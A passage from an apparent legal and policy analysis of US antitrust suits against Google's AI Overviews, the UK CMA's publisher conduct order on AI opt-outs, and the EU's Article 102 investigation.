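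The newspapers would have had standing in a market where they competed with Google, but their claim about online news failed because of how they calculated Google's market share. They alleged a share of 66%, based on all visits to 215 sites that included Google Search, YouTube and Facebook, so someone who watched an old music video on YouTube counted as a news reader. The figures also appeared to leave out visits through news apps. Judge Mehta called the inference the newspapers drew from them "utterly fanciful". He added that the newspapers had described online news as relatively easy to enter, which is hard to reconcile with a monopoly.

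Better data could correct the calculation, but the claim would probably still fail. Google would need the power to control prices or exclude competitors in online news publishing, which has hundreds of outlets. Its large share of traffic to news sites is evidence of power over distribution, which is a different market.

The judge then rejected three versions of the tying claim. The newspapers' complaint named search traffic as the tying product and news content as the tied product. Google was therefore the buyer of the supposed tied product, so the judge saw a single exchange rather than two purchases. He cited Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp's leading antitrust treatise, which says courts have treated such demands as hard bargaining and have never applied the per se rule to them.

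In a later brief, the newspapers said the tied product was AI Overviews. Judge Mehta answered that AI Overviews was a feature of Search, and doubted that people wanted it separately from the rest of the results page. If it were a separate product, he wrote, every other type of result might be one too.

This part of the ruling is open to question. Under *Jefferson Parish* and *Kodak*, the test is whether there is enough separate demand to make separate supply efficient, and people already use standalone AI search products that give written answers. Google could also show a results page without an overview, as it does for many searches. However, people may use the standalone products for long conversations and still expect a search engine to answer simple questions itself. A court could need evidence about users to decide this, but the newspapers had done little more than assert that the products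 were separate.

Judge Mehta thought the newspapers might have meant Gemini, the chatbot, and accepted that it could be a separate product. But publishers do not buy Gemini's answers, so there was still no second purchase. In a footnote, he added that such an arrangement could harm competition by depriving rivals of supplies, but the newspapers had not alleged this. He wrote that Bing and DuckDuckGo could acquire news content just as Google did.

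That last statement is broadly true of articles that anyone may crawl, but not of articles from newspapers that admitted Google and blocked other AI crawlers. The newspapers had not asked the court to examine how often this happened or whether the missing articles made competitors' products worse.

### Chegg and Penske Media

Chegg, which sells study help to students, sued on 24 February 2025. It alleged that Google had used its educational material so that Gemini models could in effect recreate it, and that Chegg lost visitors as a result. Penske Media, the owner of *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *The Hollywood Reporter*, sued on 12 September. The Columbia Journalism Review described Penske's suit as a new approach after two federal judges had ruled in June against authors who brought copyright claims over AI training.

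Both companies alleged reciprocal dealing, tying and attempted monopolisation. Penske's original complaint also accused Google of unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that Google had unfairly profited at Penske's expense. In its later brief against dismissal, Penske argued that the web rested on a "fundamental fair exchange" and that Google used its monopoly to force publishers to provide content for free. PPC Land published both documents.

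Google's main defence was that neither company had alleged even the agreement that reciprocal dealing requires (Whitford, 2025, *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case*). According to PYMNTS, Google also said that publishers were free to block indexing and that it guaranteed them no traffic.

The freedom to block indexing is a weak answer to a tying claim, because anyone can avoid a tie by giving up the first product. The railway's customers, for example, could have declined to buy its land. The argument that no traffic was guaranteed was much stronger, because it concerned whether there was a bargain at all.

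Google had two further defences. The first was that companies, including monopolists, may generally choose whom they deal with and on what terms. The Supreme Court restated this principle in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), though it recognises narrow exceptions. The second was that AI Overviews improve Google's search engine, and that courts should hesitate to treat a better product as a violation.

Neither defence fully answers the complaint about consent. The publishers objected to the condition that Google attached to indexing, not to a refusal to index them. Google could also improve its results page without using the pages of sites that object, as its Search Console setting now allows for grounding.

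After the Helena decision, Chegg and Penske told the court that their claims differed "in outcome-determinative ways" and asked for oral argument (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media seek oral argument on Google's motions to dismiss*, 2026). Judge Mehta declined a day later, calling the request "unnecessary" for the time being (MLex, *Chegg, Penske Media denied US motion for oral argument*, 2026).

The judge dismissed the Chegg and Penske suits on 30 September. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate".

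The reciprocal dealing claim failed for lack of an agreement. The companies alleged that they expected search traffic if they made their content available. "But an expectation is not an agreement," the judge wrote (quoted in Bryant 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Over Google's AI Search Summaries Dismissed*). He added that this was simply how a general search engine works.

This follows from his reasoning in March, and it seems accurate as a description of what Google has promised. Google would break no promise if a newspaper admitted Googlebot for years and received no visitors. But the law does not require equal bargaining power or negotiated terms for an agreement. In the Epic case, the Ninth Circuit held that Apple's standard contract for developers counted as an agreement even though they could only take it or leave it. Unlike publishers that simply admit Googlebot, however, those developers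 had signed a contract.

According to Singh, the judge rejected the main tying claim for a similar reason. Chegg and Penske had named search traffic as the tying product, but the judge found that Google does not make any particular amount of traffic conditional on permission for AI use. A publisher's traffic depends on several factors. Penske's other claim, that Google tied AI Overviews to Search, failed because the judge again saw one integrated product.

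Singh argues that tying, unlike reciprocal dealing, depends only on whether the seller makes one product conditional on the other, not on an agreement to exchange products. This distinction is less sharp than it sounds, because the definition in *Northern Pacific* begins with an agreement to sell. Her criticism of choosing traffic as the tying product is stronger, because Google controls whether and how a page appears but not whether a reader clicks on it. A publisher that names indexing instead can describe the condition more precisely, although Google does not guarantee to index every page either.

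The attempted monopolisation claims failed because the companies defined their market too vaguely, according to 久遠 (2026) in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, an article for a Japanese media trade site. Judge Mehta did not consider the state-law claims.

Some reports made the ruling sound broader than it was. Bryant writes that, according to the judge, antitrust law does not apply to AI Overviews of news stories. Slashdot's *Judge Dismisses Chegg and Penske Antitrust Lawsuits Targeting Google AI Search* (2026) quotes *Ars Technica* as saying that antitrust law does not apply because Google had no formal arrangement with the two companies. The lack of an agreement defeats a reciprocal dealing claim, but Section 2 covers what a monopolist does on its own. The judge rejected the attempted monopolisation claims because the market was poorly defined, not because there was no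 agreement.

The press had not reported an appeal by early December. The usual deadline for filing one is 30 days after final judgment. It is unclear whether either company has tried to amend its complaint.

### What a different case would need

The table shows how each set of plaintiffs described the tie, and the version that no court has yet considered.

| Who proposed it | Tying product | Tied product | Outcome |
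|---|---|---|---|
| Helena and Emmerich, in their complaint | Search traffic | News content for republishing and AI training | Failed: Google is the buyer of the content |
| Helena and Emmerich, in a later brief | Google Search | AI Overviews | Failed: a feature of Search |
| Judge Mehta's reading of that brief | Search traffic | Gemini | Failed: publishers do not buy Gemini |
| Chegg and Penske | Search traffic | Permission for AI training and grounding | Failed: Google does not make traffic conditional |
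| Penske | Google Search | AI Overviews | Failed: one integrated product |
| Singh and Scott Morton | Search indexing | Permission for AI training and grounding | Not tested |

The untested version would avoid the question of whether AI Overviews and Search are one product for the person searching, because it separates two uses of content that publishers demonstrably treat differently. It would still face the objection that publishers supply the second item rather than buy it. Singh describes Google as acquiring content for two purposes, which makes Google a buyer that insists on acquiring both sets of rights together. A court would have to extend tying law to a condition imposed by a buyer, or treat the conduct as monopolisation under Section 2 instead.

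Other facts could establish an agreement. The newspapers alleged that publishers who use Google's Publisher Center or Search Console must give it a perpetual, royalty-free licence to use content they submit through those tools. That would be a contract, though it may not cover pages that Googlebot collects on its own. Google's payment deals with selected publishers are also contracts, so any condition in them about AI Overviews would be in writing.

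Evidence of harm to competitors would be more useful. An AI developer could say what it pays for material that Google gets free, which publishers refuse it, and how much worse its answers are as a result. The developer would still have to show that the coupling caused the difference.

A government case would avoid several of the obstacles. The Justice Department does not have to prove antitrust injury, so the ruling that publishers are only suppliers to the search market would not block it. It can demand documents and testimony before filing a complaint, and could find out why Google's staff drew a "hard red line" against separating grounding from training. It could challenge the coupling under Section 2 as a way of maintaining the search monopoly, without having to prove an agreement with any publisher. The Federal Trade Commission, the other federal antitrust agency, could bring a similar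 case.

Singh argues for a government suit because the agencies are better equipped than private companies to bring a new kind of monopolisation claim on this scale. This is plausible for evidence and standing, but the government would still have to explain how Google's use of publishers' content without payment weakens its competitors or protects its position in search. The most promising answer is probably that Google's free access to nearly all of that content for grounding makes it harder for AI assistants to challenge Google Search. To support this, the government would need data showing that the assistants lack important material and that users notice.

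Google now lets sites leave AI Overviews and keep their snippets, so a court may see little reason to order it to do so. Judges can still issue an order if they think a defendant might go back to its old practice. A claim about grounding would therefore mostly concern the period from 2024 to 2026. Publishers who want compensation for that period would have to bring their own suits, since a government suit normally produces an order against the practice but no damages for the companies it harmed.

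A government victory can still help private plaintiffs. Gannett, the *Daily Mail* and a class of other publishers are using the Justice Department's win in the advertising case to support their own claims against Google. In October 2026, they urged a New York judge not to postpone their trial while Google appeals, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. The government filed the advertising case in January 2023, so publishers who waited for a similar victory over AI could expect to wait years.

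## What did the United Kingdom order Google to change?

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to let sites refuse AI use without losing their place in Search. It used the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which allows it to write rules for one powerful firm without first proving that the firm broke the law. The CMA therefore never had to decide whether coupling AI use with search access was a tie. American publishers have had to fit their complaint into tying law, and so far they have failed.

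### A rule instead of a lawsuit

Under the Act, the CMA first decides whether a firm has strategic market status in a particular digital activity. If it does, the CMA can impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the firm behaves in that activity. The CMA decided on 10 October 2025 that Google has this status in general search services, noting that the status does not imply that Google has acted anti-competitively. It published a draft rule on 28 January 2026, took comments, and imposed the final version, the Publisher Conduct Requirement, on 3 June. This was the first conduct requirement under the Act.

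Every such rule must pursue at least one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also be proportionate and belong to a type that the Act lists. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the decision, places the publisher controls under section 20(3)(d). That provision lets the CMA stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its generative AI alongside its search engine.

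That resembles a ban on tying, but the CMA had to prove much less than the publishers who sued in Washington. The British Act protects "users" of a service. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026) notes that using a service includes interacting with it "in any way, directly or indirectly", so a newspaper that appears in Google's results is a user even if it buys nothing. The CMA also did not have to find that Search and AI Overviews are separate products, because the Act's explanatory notes extend this type of rule to two parts of the same activity. It expected the order to put Google and its AI competitors on a more equal footing, but it did not have to show that any competitor had lost business.

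The CMA had to show that publishers had a real problem. In data from 13 news and press publishers, Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other third-party sources combined. Google also gave the CMA the results of its own randomised experiment, in which clicks to publishers fell on searches that showed an AI Overview. The CMA removed the size of the fall from the published document, so outsiders cannot compare it with the 40% fall in the academic experiments.

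The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant or Vertex AI. The order also covers Gemini and Vertex AI, because Google trains and grounds them on pages it collects for Search. The CMA was concerned that Google could otherwise use its position in search to compete in markets where it has not been designated.

### Controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding

The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to give publishers effective controls to keep pages collected for Search out of the training and grounding of its generative AI, both inside and outside Search. For grounding inside Search, publishers must be able to apply the controls to a single directory or a single page. A newspaper could then keep one investigation out of AI Overviews while leaving the rest of its site available for them.

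Google objected that page-level controls would force it to crawl sites constantly. The CMA had seen no evidence for this and noted that Google already offered similar page-level settings, such as `nosnippet`, for other purposes. But it accepted that Google needed nine months to build the control.

Fine-tuning caused more argument. The January draft did not let publishers refuse the use of their content to fine-tune the models behind AI Overviews, and the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary* shows that officials still thought this option unnecessary when they met publishers. According to Tobitt (2026), in *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google*, Google argued that there was "no realistic prospect of harm" because fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information rather than current facts. Guardian Media Group replied that fine-tuning could make models more up to date and so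 reduce what AI companies would pay for news.

Google's description fits fine-tuning that teaches a model to write a good summary. It fits less well if a company fine-tunes repeatedly on recent articles, which can add facts to the model as well as change how it writes. The CMA changed its mind and included fine-tuning in the final order. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* say that when a site disallows Google-Extended, Google should no longer use that site's pages to train the models behind AI search features. That would close the gap Eli Collins described in the American trial.

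Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld pages out of the fine-tuning of models it uses "exclusively" for AI answers. The order covers the models that generate those answers and does not contain the word "exclusively". Google had also told the CMA that it uses some of these models for other search tasks, including ranking. Those models fall within the order's wording but perhaps outside Google's assurance.

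Publishers had asked for separate controls over training, fine-tuning and grounding, and for separate choices about AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA thought more controls could make the choice too complicated. As a result, a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of fine-tuning must use Google-Extended, and so can't be cited in the Gemini app.

### Ranking, data and attribution

Google must not penalise a publisher for using the controls, for example by ranking its pages lower in the rest of Search. The CMA adds that publishers should not lose their snippets by opting out, as they did when they used `nosnippet`. It recognises that Google may be unable to prevent every indirect effect on ranking. The ban applies only to Search "outside of search generative AI features". If Google moves its Top Stories row into an AI Overview and a newspaper that has opted out disappears from the row,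 the newspaper may have no remedy under this clause.

Google must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI features, how many people click, and what share of appearances leads to a click, separately from the figures for ordinary search results. It must let publishers identify visits that come from AI features, so that a newspaper can see in its own analytics whether those readers stay or subscribe. But the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), a summary for publishers, confirms that Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google had argued that people move between the two and that separate figures would be too volatile to be useful. Publishers will therefore be unable to tell from Google's data whether one feature sends them readers and the other does not.

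Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach them. The CMA's draft had referred to content that made a "significant contribution" to an answer, but the CMA dropped the phrase after Google said this could force it to list dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA also dropped a demand for accuracy statistics, because readers would have had no equivalent figures for Google's competitors. Google must instead explain how it measures accuracy and deals with mistakes. The CMA refused to require a complaints process because Google's index covers billions of websites and a publisher can withdraw a page that Google misquotes.

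### Where the order stops

Google does not have to remove pages from models already trained on them, so an opt-out protects a newspaper's archive only as Google replaces those models.

The order forbids Google to get round an opt-out by, for instance, knowingly paying another company to crawl the site. But the CMA considers it reasonable for Google to use open-source datasets that contain the same pages, provided the pages were obtained legally. DMG Media called this an "overseas dataset loophole" and wanted the CMA to specify that the datasets must have complied with British copyright law. The CMA replied that such datasets are available to everyone. That is a good answer if the aim is to stop Google from exploiting its search monopoly, because its competitors can download the same files, but it does little for a publisher that wants its articles kept out of Gemini.

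The duties apply to AI output that Google shows to people in the United Kingdom, which Google can judge from the location their device reports. A Mississippi newspaper can therefore refuse to let Google use its content in answers shown in Manchester, but the order gives British publishers no such right over answers shown abroad. The CMA based the duties on readers' location so that all publishers competing for the same British audience would have the same choices. Google has made its Search Console setting available worldwide, but this order does not require Google to keep the setting outside the United Kingdom. The CMA extended the ban on penalties beyond the United Kingdom because publishers feared that Google might downrank them in other countries.

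The order also leaves it to sites to opt out. DMG Media wanted Google to ask sites for permission first, as European data protection law requires publishers to do when they seek their own users' consent.

The CMA still allows Google to advertise the benefits of staying in and to negotiate agreements with publishers about how they use the controls, so Google could pay a newspaper not to opt out. The reported threat to drop publishers from pilot deals might count as a penalty, but probably only if Google withheld money for something other than the AI use the publishers had refused.

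### Compliance in December 2026

Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026. The table compares them with what Google had introduced by then.

| Duty | In force from | Google's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let sites refuse grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode, for a whole site or a directory | 3 December 2026 | Search Console setting available |
| Let sites refuse the same use for a single page | 3 March 2027 | Not yet due |
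| Let sites refuse training and fine-tuning of search AI models | 3 December 2026 | Google directs owners to Google-Extended; its exact reach is unclear |
| Let sites refuse training and grounding outside Search | 3 December 2026 | Google-Extended, for both uses together |
| Do not penalise sites that opt out | 3 December 2026 | Google says the setting does not affect ranking elsewhere in Search |
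| Give publishers engagement data | 3 December 2026 | Impressions since June, clicks since 1 December |
| Explain the controls and attribute sources clearly | 3 December 2026 | Help pages and links in answers; no published assessment |

A control may be in place but not work inside Google's systems. Google's first compliance report covers the six months to 3 December and is due on 3 January 2027, according to the CMA's *Notice under section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. It must include data on how many publishers use each control and describe how Google has tested the controls. The CMA will then decide how much of the report Google must publish, so publishers will probably wait longer to see any of it.

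In January the CMA proposed that an independent firm carry out an initial audit, including attempts to make opted-out pages appear in AI answers, because publishers did not trust Google to operate its controls as described. Google called an outside audit inefficient and disproportionate, and the final order relies on Google's own plans and reports instead. The CMA can still commission an independent report, demand documents or open an investigation if it has concerns. Under the Act, it can fine a firm that breaks a conduct requirement up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

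The decision to drop the audit is a weakness because the most disputed part of the order applies to fine-tuned models. A newspaper can search for its own articles in AI Overviews, but it cannot inspect a fine-tuned model.

### Should Google run a separate crawler for AI?

Many publishers wanted a different remedy, called crawler separation. It would require Google to use one crawler for search and others for AI, so that a site could allow the first and block the rest. One proposal the CMA considered had three crawlers, one for the search index, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding.

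Cloudflare made the most detailed case for requiring Google to use a separate crawler for AI. Palmieri and Hufnagel argue that opt-out controls leave publishers dependent on tools that Google designs and runs, and that publishers cannot enforce themselves. With a separate AI crawler, a site could use a firewall to stop the copying. They say Google already runs nearly 20 other crawlers, and that separation could reduce the load on sites' servers because many would block the AI crawler. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many of Cloudflare's customers blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. The Guardian, the *Daily Mail*'s owner and the News Media Association, a trade body for British news publishers, also supported separation.

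Cloudflare has a commercial interest in separate crawlers because they would make the blocking tools it sells more useful. Google and Microsoft also had commercial reasons to oppose the idea, since each uses one main crawler for search and AI. Google called separation an "extreme structural remedy" that would disrupt Search and its users, and Microsoft told the CMA that separation would be disproportionate.

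Google estimated its own direct costs at more than £150 million a year, averaged over five years, mainly for building and running a second crawler and index. It expected further costs for retraining its models on the separate data. It estimated the cost to website owners and hosting companies at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google told the CMA to treat the estimates as "directional only".

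The CMA therefore made its own rough estimate of what a second Google crawler would cost websites. OpenAI's crawlers worked at about 30% of Googlebot's scale, so the CMA assumed that the second crawler would copy about 30% of Google's index each month, or 30 million of its roughly 100 million gigabytes. At 12 cents a gigabyte, sending that data would cost websites about $43 million a year. After converting this to pounds, assuming no cost in the first year and discounting later years, the CMA put the cost at about £25 million a year, or £50 million if the crawler copied twice as much.

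The price was Google Cloud's rate for a customer's first terabyte, and a site that pays its host a flat fee might notice no extra cost. The CMA's estimate of Google's additional electricity bill, £30 million to £45 million a year, is even less reliable. The CMA took the energy use of Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies web pages, and multiplied it more than a thousandfold to match the number of Googlebot's requests, then by fifty because Googlebot also collects images and code. It described the method as "highly illustrative".

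The CMA did not accept Cloudflare's point about Google's other crawlers. In June it answered that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its remaining crawlers together. These figures come from a blog post by the software company Thunderbit, a weak source for a regulator's decision, although Cloudflare data that the CMA used in January gave Googlebot a similar share, 45%. The figures support the CMA's narrower claim that Google's small crawlers are a poor guide to the cost of a second crawler covering the whole web.

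The controls build on systems Google already has, so they would almost certainly be cheaper than a second crawler even if Google's estimates were several times too high. Cloudflare is right that a site that blocked the AI crawler would receive fewer crawler visits. But the great majority of sites don't block any AI crawlers, so a second Google crawler would probably increase the load on them.

The CMA rejected separation because it considered the two remedies "comparably effective", and the Act requires it to choose the least burdensome of equally effective measures. The greater burden of separation might have been justified if it were substantially more effective.

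The CMA treated a separate crawler and the controls as equal mainly because a separate crawler would not stop Google from reusing data internally. Suppose a newspaper blocks Google's AI crawler but admits Googlebot, which copies the article about the flood barrier. Google could still pass that copy to the team that runs AI Overviews, and the newspaper's firewall could not prevent it. The CMA would have to forbid this reuse and check that Google complied, as it must with the controls.

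This is a strong reply to the claim that separate crawlers would free publishers from having to trust Google. They would still let a publisher see in its server logs how often Google collected pages for AI. The publisher could use that record in negotiations or charge for each visit. The CMA decided that publishers did not need this information to make an informed choice. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics, reported that several participants in the CMA's roundtables preferred separate crawlers because they doubted that the opt-out would work. Their doubts would be less persuasive if the CMA had kept the independent audit.

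### Will publishers dare to use it?

Other critics accept that the controls may work, but several told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that opting out would be too risky for publishers. The CMA had conceded in January that opting out might still carry "material costs", and that these could grow if AI became more central to Search. It argued that the controls would restrain Google even if few publishers used them, because Google would know that publishers could opt out.

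That argument depends on whether the threat is believable. Liu found that almost no large sites left in the first eleven weeks, but this does not refute the argument, since a publisher can use a threat to leave without carrying it out. But if every newspaper expects its competitors to stay, as in the example of the *Courier* and the *Herald*, Google has little reason to worry that any one of them will leave.

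The CMA estimated the order's benefits at £6 million to £17 million a year, allowing for no benefit in the first year. It reached this figure by assuming that the order would protect 0.2% of British publishers' digital revenue, which it put at between £3.5 billion and £9 billion a year. Google estimated the cost of the data, explanations and attribution at up to £3.5 million a year, and the CMA considered some of that too high. Because the 0.2% is an assumption, the calculation shows only that a small effect could justify the cost. The CMA believes the true benefits are larger because its figure leaves out much of the wider value of news to society.

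The protection for ordinary results also becomes less valuable as Google puts more AI into Search. On 19 May 2026, two weeks before the order, Google announced new AI features for Search, including agents that carry out tasks for users. The CMA said it would monitor the effects. In July its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, wrote to a House of Lords committee that the CMA was ready to bring forward further measures, including work on payment for content, if the order did not produce a fair exchange.

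In *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute at Georgetown University in Washington predicted that the CMA's proposals for Search as a whole would fail to bring about fair dealing or open choices. In a shorter commentary, the institute traced Google's power to the agreements that make it the default search engine on other companies' products. The proposals did not address those agreements. This is a fair criticism of the wider package. The publisher rule was never likely to reduce Google's share of search, but it can change what Google may demand in return for a listing. The institute accepted that the rule might also influence how crawlers treat websites more generally.

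### One firm's burden, and copyright

Google complained that the rule could place it under "heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". ICLE similarly warned that Google would need effective consent for grounding while other developers faced only ordinary copyright law. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Google, considered the CMA "poorly placed" to regulate transparency about AI training. It said disclosures could help people exploit the models and expose commercial secrets.

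The CMA addressed some of these objections by letting Google withhold information that would seriously harm its legitimate business interests, if it tells the regulator what it has left out. The CMA did not accept that unequal treatment was a flaw. Publishers can block OpenAI's crawlers without disappearing from the dominant search engine, so OpenAI lacks the power the rule is meant to limit. The complaint is stronger for the Gemini app, which competes directly with ChatGPT and is outside the designation, but Google already offered an opt-out there, so the added burden is small.

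The order's relationship with copyright is harder to settle. The British government consulted in December 2024 on what AI developers may do with copyrighted work and was still developing its policy when the CMA acted. Some publishers argued that by admitting Googlebot they had agreed only to let Google display and link to their pages in search results, and that Google should need explicit permission for anything more. An opt-out could weaken that argument in practice, because Google could say that sites that did not use it had no objection.

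The order does not give Google a copyright licence, and a site that does not change the setting keeps any legal claim it already had. The CMA describes the rule as independent of copyright policy and has promised to review it if the two become inconsistent. The order will remain in force until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

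## How do the EU and other jurisdictions treat the same conduct?

EU competition law gives publishers an argument that they lack under American law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans firms from abusing a dominant position, and the first abuse it lists is imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions". A dominant firm can therefore break the law by imposing unfair terms on its suppliers, even if this harms no competitor. Lawyers call this exploitative abuse, to distinguish it from the more familiar exclusionary abuse, which weakens the firm's rivals.

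The European Commission, which enforces Article 102 across the EU, is investigating Google for both exploitation and exclusion. The exploitation concern is that publishers supply material for AI answers without payment or choice. The exclusion concern is that other AI developers can't get the same material on the same terms.

### Tying and self-preferencing

Article 102 also prohibits making a contract conditional on "supplementary obligations" that have no connection with its subject. In 2004 the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by refusing to supply Windows without its own media player, and the EU's General Court upheld that finding in 2007. The Commission had to show that Windows and the media player were separate products, that Microsoft dominated the market for PC operating systems, that customers could not get Windows without the player, and that the tie threatened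 to shut out competitors. Microsoft could still have defended the tie by showing a good reason for it, but it did not.

Those requirements resemble the American ones, with two differences that help publishers. Article 102 covers what a dominant firm does on its own, so a publisher would not have to prove an agreement with Google, the point on which Chegg's and Penske's reciprocal dealing claims failed. An "obligation" also need not be a purchase, so a duty to license articles fits the wording of the treaty more easily than it fits American tying law, under which courts look for a buyer of the second product. Harm to competitors would be as hard to prove as in the United States, since a publisher that supplies Google can still supply everyone else.

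A dominant firm can also exclude rivals by favouring its own services. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its shopping comparison service at the top of its results while demoting competing ones, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. Google's placement of AI Overviews above its links looks similar, but the competing shopping services depended on Google for visitors, whereas most people reach ChatGPT directly. Publishers do depend on Google for visitors, but they would have to show that they compete with an AI Overview. A complaint from either group would concern where Google puts its answers, not whether publishers consented to them.

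The EU can act more quickly in such cases under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google Search ranks Google's own services, including its flight and hotel search, more favourably than others. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the fine is €460 million and that the finding does not cover AI Overviews.

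According to the law firm Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight*, using the DMA for AI content too would have spared the Commission arguments about market definition and effects on competitors, while allowing fines as large as those under Article 102. The firm thinks the Commission chose Article 102 because some of the conduct fell outside the DMA's prohibitions.

### When is a trading condition unfair?

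A dominant firm's condition is unfair if the firm imposes it on its trading partners, it harms their interests, and it is either unnecessary for a legitimate aim or out of proportion to that aim. In 2024 the Commission applied a version of this test to Apple, which had stopped music apps from telling iPhone users about cheaper subscriptions elsewhere, and fined it more than €1.8 billion.

In a 1974 case closer to the publishers' situation, authors and composers also had to give up control over their work to get a service they needed from a dominant firm. SABAM, a Belgian society that collected their royalties, required members to assign their rights to it on very broad terms. The Court of Justice held that a dominant society could abuse its position by imposing obligations that were not absolutely necessary for its purpose and that unfairly restricted members' freedom to exercise their copyright.

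The first part of the test is whether Google is dominant and whether it imposed the condition. The Commission had already found Google dominant in general search in its decisions on shopping services and Android phones. Google did not negotiate the condition, and until the Search Console setting arrived, sites had to accept it or lose at least their snippets. Google's possible defence that any site was free to block its crawler is as weak here as in the American cases.

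The second part of the test concerns harm to publishers. AI Overviews reduce clicks on the searches where they appear, and Google paid most publishers nothing. Google would point out that publishers still gain from being in Search, but that gain comes from the listing, and the test concerns harm from the added condition. The condition harms publishers that would be better off with a listing and a free choice about AI. Liu's finding that almost no large sites left AI Overviews once they could complicates the case for harm, though publishers may stay only because their competitors do.

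The third part is whether Google needed the condition. Google has a legitimate interest in giving people complete and accurate answers and in avoiding a confusing results page. But in 2026 it built a setting that lets sites refuse AI answers and keep their snippets, and Search kept working. This makes it hard to argue that the condition was unavoidable, though the Commission would still have to consider what was feasible in May 2024. The internal slide describing separate control over grounding as a "hard red line" would help the Commission, because it shows that Google's staff had thought about the alternative.

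The result differs between the uses Google makes of content, and it changed when the setting arrived:

| Condition | Imposed by Google? | Harmful to publishers? | Unnecessary or disproportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply text for AI Overviews or lose snippets (May 2024 to mid-2026) | Yes | Probably | Probably, since Google has since dropped it |
| Appear in AI Overviews without payment (since the setting) | Doubtful, because a site can leave | Disputed, as few sites have left | Depends on what a fair payment would be |
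| Allow fine-tuning of search models | Yes, unless Google-Extended now prevents it | Hard to measure | Probably, as the UK has ordered an opt-out |

Payment appears separately in the table because EU law has a different test for unfair prices. In *United Brands* (1978), a case about bananas, the Court of Justice compared the price with the cost of production and then asked whether the price was unfair in itself or compared with competing products. This method suits cases where a seller charges too much. To show that Google pays too little, a regulator would need to know what an article is worth in an AI answer. It could look at AI developers' licences with large publishers and Google's own deals with some of them, but these are of little use in valuing a recipe site that no developer has ever paid.

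### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened case AT.40983 on 9 December 2025. It is concerned that Google may have imposed unfair terms on publishers and creators, or put rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself privileged access to publishers' and creators' content (*Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*).

The Commission is examining how far AI Overviews and AI Mode rely on publishers' pages without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers could refuse this use without losing access to Search. The announcement raises AI training in connection with YouTube but does not mention Gemini's training on web pages.

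Anyone who uploads a video to YouTube must give Google permission to use it for several purposes, including training generative models. Google pays creators nothing for that use, and YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on its videos.

YouTube's ban on rival AI developers using its videos gives the Commission a stronger exclusion case on video than on articles. A newspaper can admit OpenAI's crawler as well as Google's, but YouTube keeps OpenAI out of the largest collection of online video. Creators could still send OpenAI their original files, but no developer could easily make separate arrangements with millions of people. The exclusion comes from YouTube's ban, though, not from the terms creators accept. If the Commission made Google let creators refuse AI use of their videos, creators would be better off, but competitors would still have no access to the videos of those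 who agreed.

Google responded that the investigation "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever" (quoted in Cousins, 2026, in *Artificial intelligence*).

In its latest known step, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July 2026, with answers due on 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked whether publishers would use Google's new opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's plan, announced in May, to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single AI search. By early December the press had not reported any formal charges or decision, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing.

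The questions suggest that the case may depend on whether the opt-out is good enough. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) raises the same objection that critics made to the UK order, that publishers may lose too much by opting out for it to be a real choice. No opt-out could fully answer this objection, because a newspaper that leaves the most prominent part of the results page loses the visibility of being there.

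The Commission could end the case in two main ways. It could find an infringement, order Google to change its conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Or it could accept binding commitments from Google without deciding whether Google broke the law. An infringement finding would help publishers who want compensation for 2024 to 2026, because national courts must follow it. If the Commission accepted commitments instead, publishers would have to prove the abuse themselves.

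Publishers have continued to complain, and five French organisations wrote to the Commission on 29 October 2026, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). They promised evidence gathered since AI Overviews launched in France on 22 July, but their public statement contains no traffic figures. French evidence could be unusually informative because Google opened the opt-out to all sites less than six weeks after that launch, so French publishers have been able to opt out for most of the time AI Overviews has been available there.

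### Two answers to the same demand

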